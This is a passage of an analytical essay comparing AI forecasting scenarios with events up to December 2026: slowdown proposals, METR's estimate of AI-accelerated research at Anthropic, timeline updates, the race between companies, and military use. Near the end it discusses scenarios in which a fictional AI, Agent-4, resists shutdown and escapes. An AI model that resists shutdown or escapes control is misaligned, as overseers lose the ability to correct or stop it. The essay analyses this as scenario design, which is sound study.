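Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September and proposed an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the September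 call. It also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" among states on human oversight, independent checks, and disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so it could bring most of the important powers into one agreement. But the compact would need the consent of the American president, who has just rejected global rules.

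| Step in 2026 | Who took it | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel | American and Chinese governments | Agreement between states |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Understanding between leaders |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | AI companies, with the American government | Voluntary company pledge |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of AI companies | Request to the American government |
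| Waiting period and powers to block training | Dario Amodei | Proposal for an American law |
| Manchester Compact | British government | Proposal for an agreement among states |

If American companies observed Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days before each new generation and Chinese companies did not, three or four waits would use up the eight-month lead that one critic of *AI 2040* estimates. American companies might lose less of their lead than that, since Chinese companies would probably slow down too. To keep waiting once the lead was gone without falling behind, the United States would need a matching promise from China, and the two governments have not yet begun to negotiate one.

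## How well do events so far fit the alternatives?

Events up to December 2026 were a fairly severe test of the assumptions about speed, but only a partial test of those about diffusion and the number of leaders. They barely tested the assumptions about war, because nearly every war and treaty in the counter-scenarios happens in 2027 or later.

### Slower than the story at first

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote *AI 2027*, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

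The results varied a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the scenario had AI scoring 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. The estimated speed-up of research from AI was lower than the scenario assumed, mainly because its authors had since lowered their estimate for early 2025. The average also depends on the weighting. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by type, gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84, though Lifland and Kokotajlo think this is a worse guide.

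At 65 per cent of the original pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed the takeoff back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly. Their dates were close to those in *AI 2027 Thoughts*, which put the key decisions around 2030, but far from Erdil's estimate of 20 years.

Over the next six months, the group's forecasts moved earlier. The table shows when Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was an even chance of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

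| Date of forecast | Pace compared with *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | About 65% | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About 65% | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change was only partly due to new data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the length of coding task AI could manage was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. But Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed at 80 per cent of tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

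Nobody knows what length of task an automated coder would really have to manage. So Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that uses the amount by which AI speeds up programmers. Suppose programmers now work *u* times as fast with AI as without it, and the extra speed, *u* − 1, doubles every *d* months. The time until the speed-up reaches *U* is

*t* = *d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

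Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. These give about 21 months, or May 2028. His overall forecast, which combines several methods, was for a date six months earlier.

A mistake about the present speed-up makes little difference to when the automated coder arrives. A METR study measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was an underestimate. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the automated coder by about a year. The doubling time matters more. If it were ten months instead of five, the wait would double to three and a half years.

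### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

The largest change came in November, after METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

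*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from these figures that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. We can check this with simple arithmetic, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which added to 1 gives 1.7. *AI 2027* doesn't reach this speed-up until the spring of 2027, so on this measure reality is five months ahead of the scenario. The 1.7 isn't comparable with the multiplier of 1.5 that OpenBrain reaches in early 2026, because OpenBrain's figure covers only algorithms.

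The July and November comparisons with the scenario measure different things. The July figure, about 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, averages many indicators, including benchmark scores, revenue and compute. The November comparison covers only AI's contribution to research, which was five months ahead of the scenario after being behind it in February.

The team then fed the estimate into its forecasting model, which simulates many possible futures, and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In these futures, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A company would rather use such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler methods gave later dates, from July 2027 to mid-2028. The dates also moved later when the team required the simulated futures to also match a speed-up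 of 1.2 in May 2026.

All the forecasters now think that, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, as it does in *AI 2027*. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Before METR's report, even their fastest forecast put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4 per cent. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and had not worked out why their model had been so wrong.

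### How firm is the estimate?

The figure of 1.7 is quite uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times its old rate, or as much as 3 times. Assuming that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra speed, which is a guess, its contribution is a factor of 1.24 if the true figure is 1.3 and 2.6 if it is 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

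Outsiders cannot check the guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work. But METR depends on companies for access and acknowledges that criticising redactions could reduce that access.

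The public evidence is weaker. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the models Anthropic has released could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Only its unreleased models suggest that progress remains faster. A single jump would not justify extrapolating to an intelligence explosion.

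If METR is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers a great deal. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much by working backwards from the doubling. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve at more than twice their old rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so AI must multiply that work by between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the estimate to about ten times.

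Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. By contrast, respondents to a spring survey on AI use by METR (2026) said AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, and METR saw some reason to think even that was too high. Anthropic's internal models may be much better than the tools the respondents had. But the gap could also mean that METR has overestimated the acceleration, or AI's share of it.

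If the estimate is correct, it is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow, according to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). A doubling of progress with no extra growth in compute rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit progress later, and Davidson always found this version of the bottleneck objection the most plausible. So the evidence now counts heavily against the alternatives with a late timeline, but much less against those with a slow takeoff.

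Others also expect fast progress but are more cautious about the date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and warns against plans that fail if it takes longer. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

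### Do long tasks in tests mean long tasks at work?

Ramez Naam makes the strongest case against the November forecast in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. Extrapolating METR's results suggests that by September the best models should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. The central estimate from OpenAI's records is about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference. Naam adds that the gap was growing.

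The figure is so low partly because the standard of reliability is high. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. An agent that succeeds about half the time can still be very useful to a researcher who can check its work and run it again.

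Naam's comparison uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has published less. Naam acknowledges the objection that Anthropic's models could therefore be further ahead. Another is that records of real work may include tasks that nobody could have completed.

Statisticians have also questioned METR's task lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. AIs went from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time is reliable but that the lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

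A constant error of that size would not change the forecasts much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress, and even Naam's factor of 133 equals about two years. The more serious challenge to *AI 2027* is Naam's claim that ability at real work is growing more slowly than ability in tests, though his evidence covers only June to October.

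AI also seems to have improved most where computers can check the answers. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a harder test, in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so this may be where reliance on humans limits progress longest.

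### Is there one leader?

The race between released models is closer than in *AI 2027*. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above OpenAI's previous best. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead amounted to about four months of progress. Eight days later, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model had roughly tied the record.

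This looks more like Steven Veld's scenario, with its one-month gaps, or the evenly matched companies of Big AI than like OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months. But models that tie on the index can still differ on real work. When Epoch AI tried the models on tasks from its own research, OpenAI's scored 65 per cent on average, 17 points less than Anthropic's. Release dates can also give a false picture of the gap, since both companies have stronger models they haven't released.

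METR's figures leave open the possibility that one company will pull away. If Anthropic kept improving at 1.9 times the old rate while its rivals managed 1.4, it would gain on them each year by about six months of progress at the old rate, which could give it a lead like OpenBrain's. But METR doubts that the difference is entirely real. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, for example, and its faster improvement could also mean that it had been catching up.

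China's position is close to the one in *AI 2027* and in Veld's scenario, which both put its leading company about six months behind. *Is it Actually a Deal?* estimated the real gap at perhaps eight months. If American progress has doubled in speed, eight months now equals sixteen months of progress at the old rate. But theft could close the gap quickly. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights.

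### Has AI spread through the economy?

More than a billion people now use AI. Its success rate on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41 per cent in about a year. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues.

None of this has clearly raised productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) that American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 per cent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

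Epoch AI's tests on its own work suggest one reason. On every task, all six recent models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Two of Anthropic's models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. A company can save money with work of that quality, but it still needs someone to find the mistakes.

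Weak productivity gains fit the idea that AI is a normal technology, but they are little evidence against *AI 2027*, in which companies automate research before they transform the wider economy. The two accounts' predictions will differ most clearly if a superhuman AI researcher appears. Until then, Epoch's tests are evidence against the view that AI will replace most office workers in 2027.

Armies are adopting AI faster than productivity figures suggest. In the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, an AI-enabled targeting system called Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). This supports the mixed case, in which AI changes war years before it changes the economy. The number of strikes doesn't show that the system chose targets well. One strike killed about 120 children at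 a school, and press reports partly blame over-reliance on AI. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

### Have the predicted conflicts happened?

Yitz's story is the main one that sets a war in 2026, and neither the depression nor the invasion of Taiwan it describes has happened. The story was an illustration, not a forecast, so this is weak evidence about the chance of a war over Taiwan in some other year.

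The other conflicts are still ahead. Harms suggests a blockade of Taiwan by August 2027, Iran strikes an American company's data centre that December in Veld's story, and "Hot War" begins in August 2028. The real war on Iran is a poor test of these stories because it shows AI being used as a weapon, whereas the stories are about whether a country would go to war to stop a rival's AI.

Peace so far is also weak evidence for the scenarios that expect restraint. A government has a motive for preventive war only once it foresees a large shift in power. If METR's estimate is right, such a shift may be getting closer. But a rival government would have learned this from a public report in November, and is unlikely to have decided on a war by December.

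### What can a story prove?

The scenarios are more useful for finding possible causes of war than for measuring how much each cause matters. The AI Futures Project designed Veld's story partly as a controlled comparison. But separating the effects of its two main changes, the close race and an Agent-4 that resists being shut down, takes four stories:

| | Agent-4 accepts shutdown | Agent-4 resists |
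|---|---|---|
| **One clear leader** | Slowdown ending of *AI 2027* | Not written |
| **Close race** | Not written | Veld's scenario |

Without the other two stories, a reader can't tell whether the threats of war in Veld's scenario come from the close race or from Agent-4's escape. Veld also changed three smaller assumptions, and testing every combination of the five would take 32 stories. Even then, the comparison would show only what the writers believed, since the same people would decide what happened in every story.

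In war games, people other than a scenario's writers make some of the decisions. The AI Futures Project lists such games among the sources for *AI 2027*, along with trends, expert advice and experience at OpenAI. Kokotajlo says that events like those in Veld's story often happen in his group's games. This is some evidence that the story makes sense to people playing presidents and executives, but it doesn't show how often such events would happen in reality. The players know that the game is about dangerous AI, while real leaders may not believe in the danger, and calling a bluff in a game puts no lives at risk.

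A detailed scenario makes gaps in a plan easier to see. *AI 2040* had to describe who destroys the data centres if the deal fails, which gave Forethought something specific to criticise. Many proposals for an AI treaty don't go into that much detail. But each added event makes the whole story less likely to come true, even if it makes the scenario more convincing.

The largest gap is the lack of probabilities for war. The Centre for Future Generations chose not to assign any, RAND picked its eight futures for their impact, and Burdette and Demelash call a preventive attack unlikely without giving a number. To use invented numbers, suppose someone gave a fast takeoff a 20 per cent chance before November, and thinks METR's findings were three times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it is not. That person should now give it about 43 per cent. If the chance of war is 10 per cent with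 a fast takeoff and 4 per cent with a slow one, the overall risk of war rises from 5.2 to about 6.6 per cent. METR's report helps estimate only the chance of a fast takeoff, and the effect on the risk of war depends just as much on how likely war is under each kind of takeoff.

For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what might follow if AI progress became three times as fast. The study used an unprecedented fall in the world's energy consumption and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID-19 as signs of instability. A nuclear war might well cause such a fall, but so might a pandemic or an economic collapse, so the answers can't be read as a forecast of war. Researchers could ask the same forecasters directly about war between the United States and China, once assuming a fast takeoff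 and once assuming a slow one.
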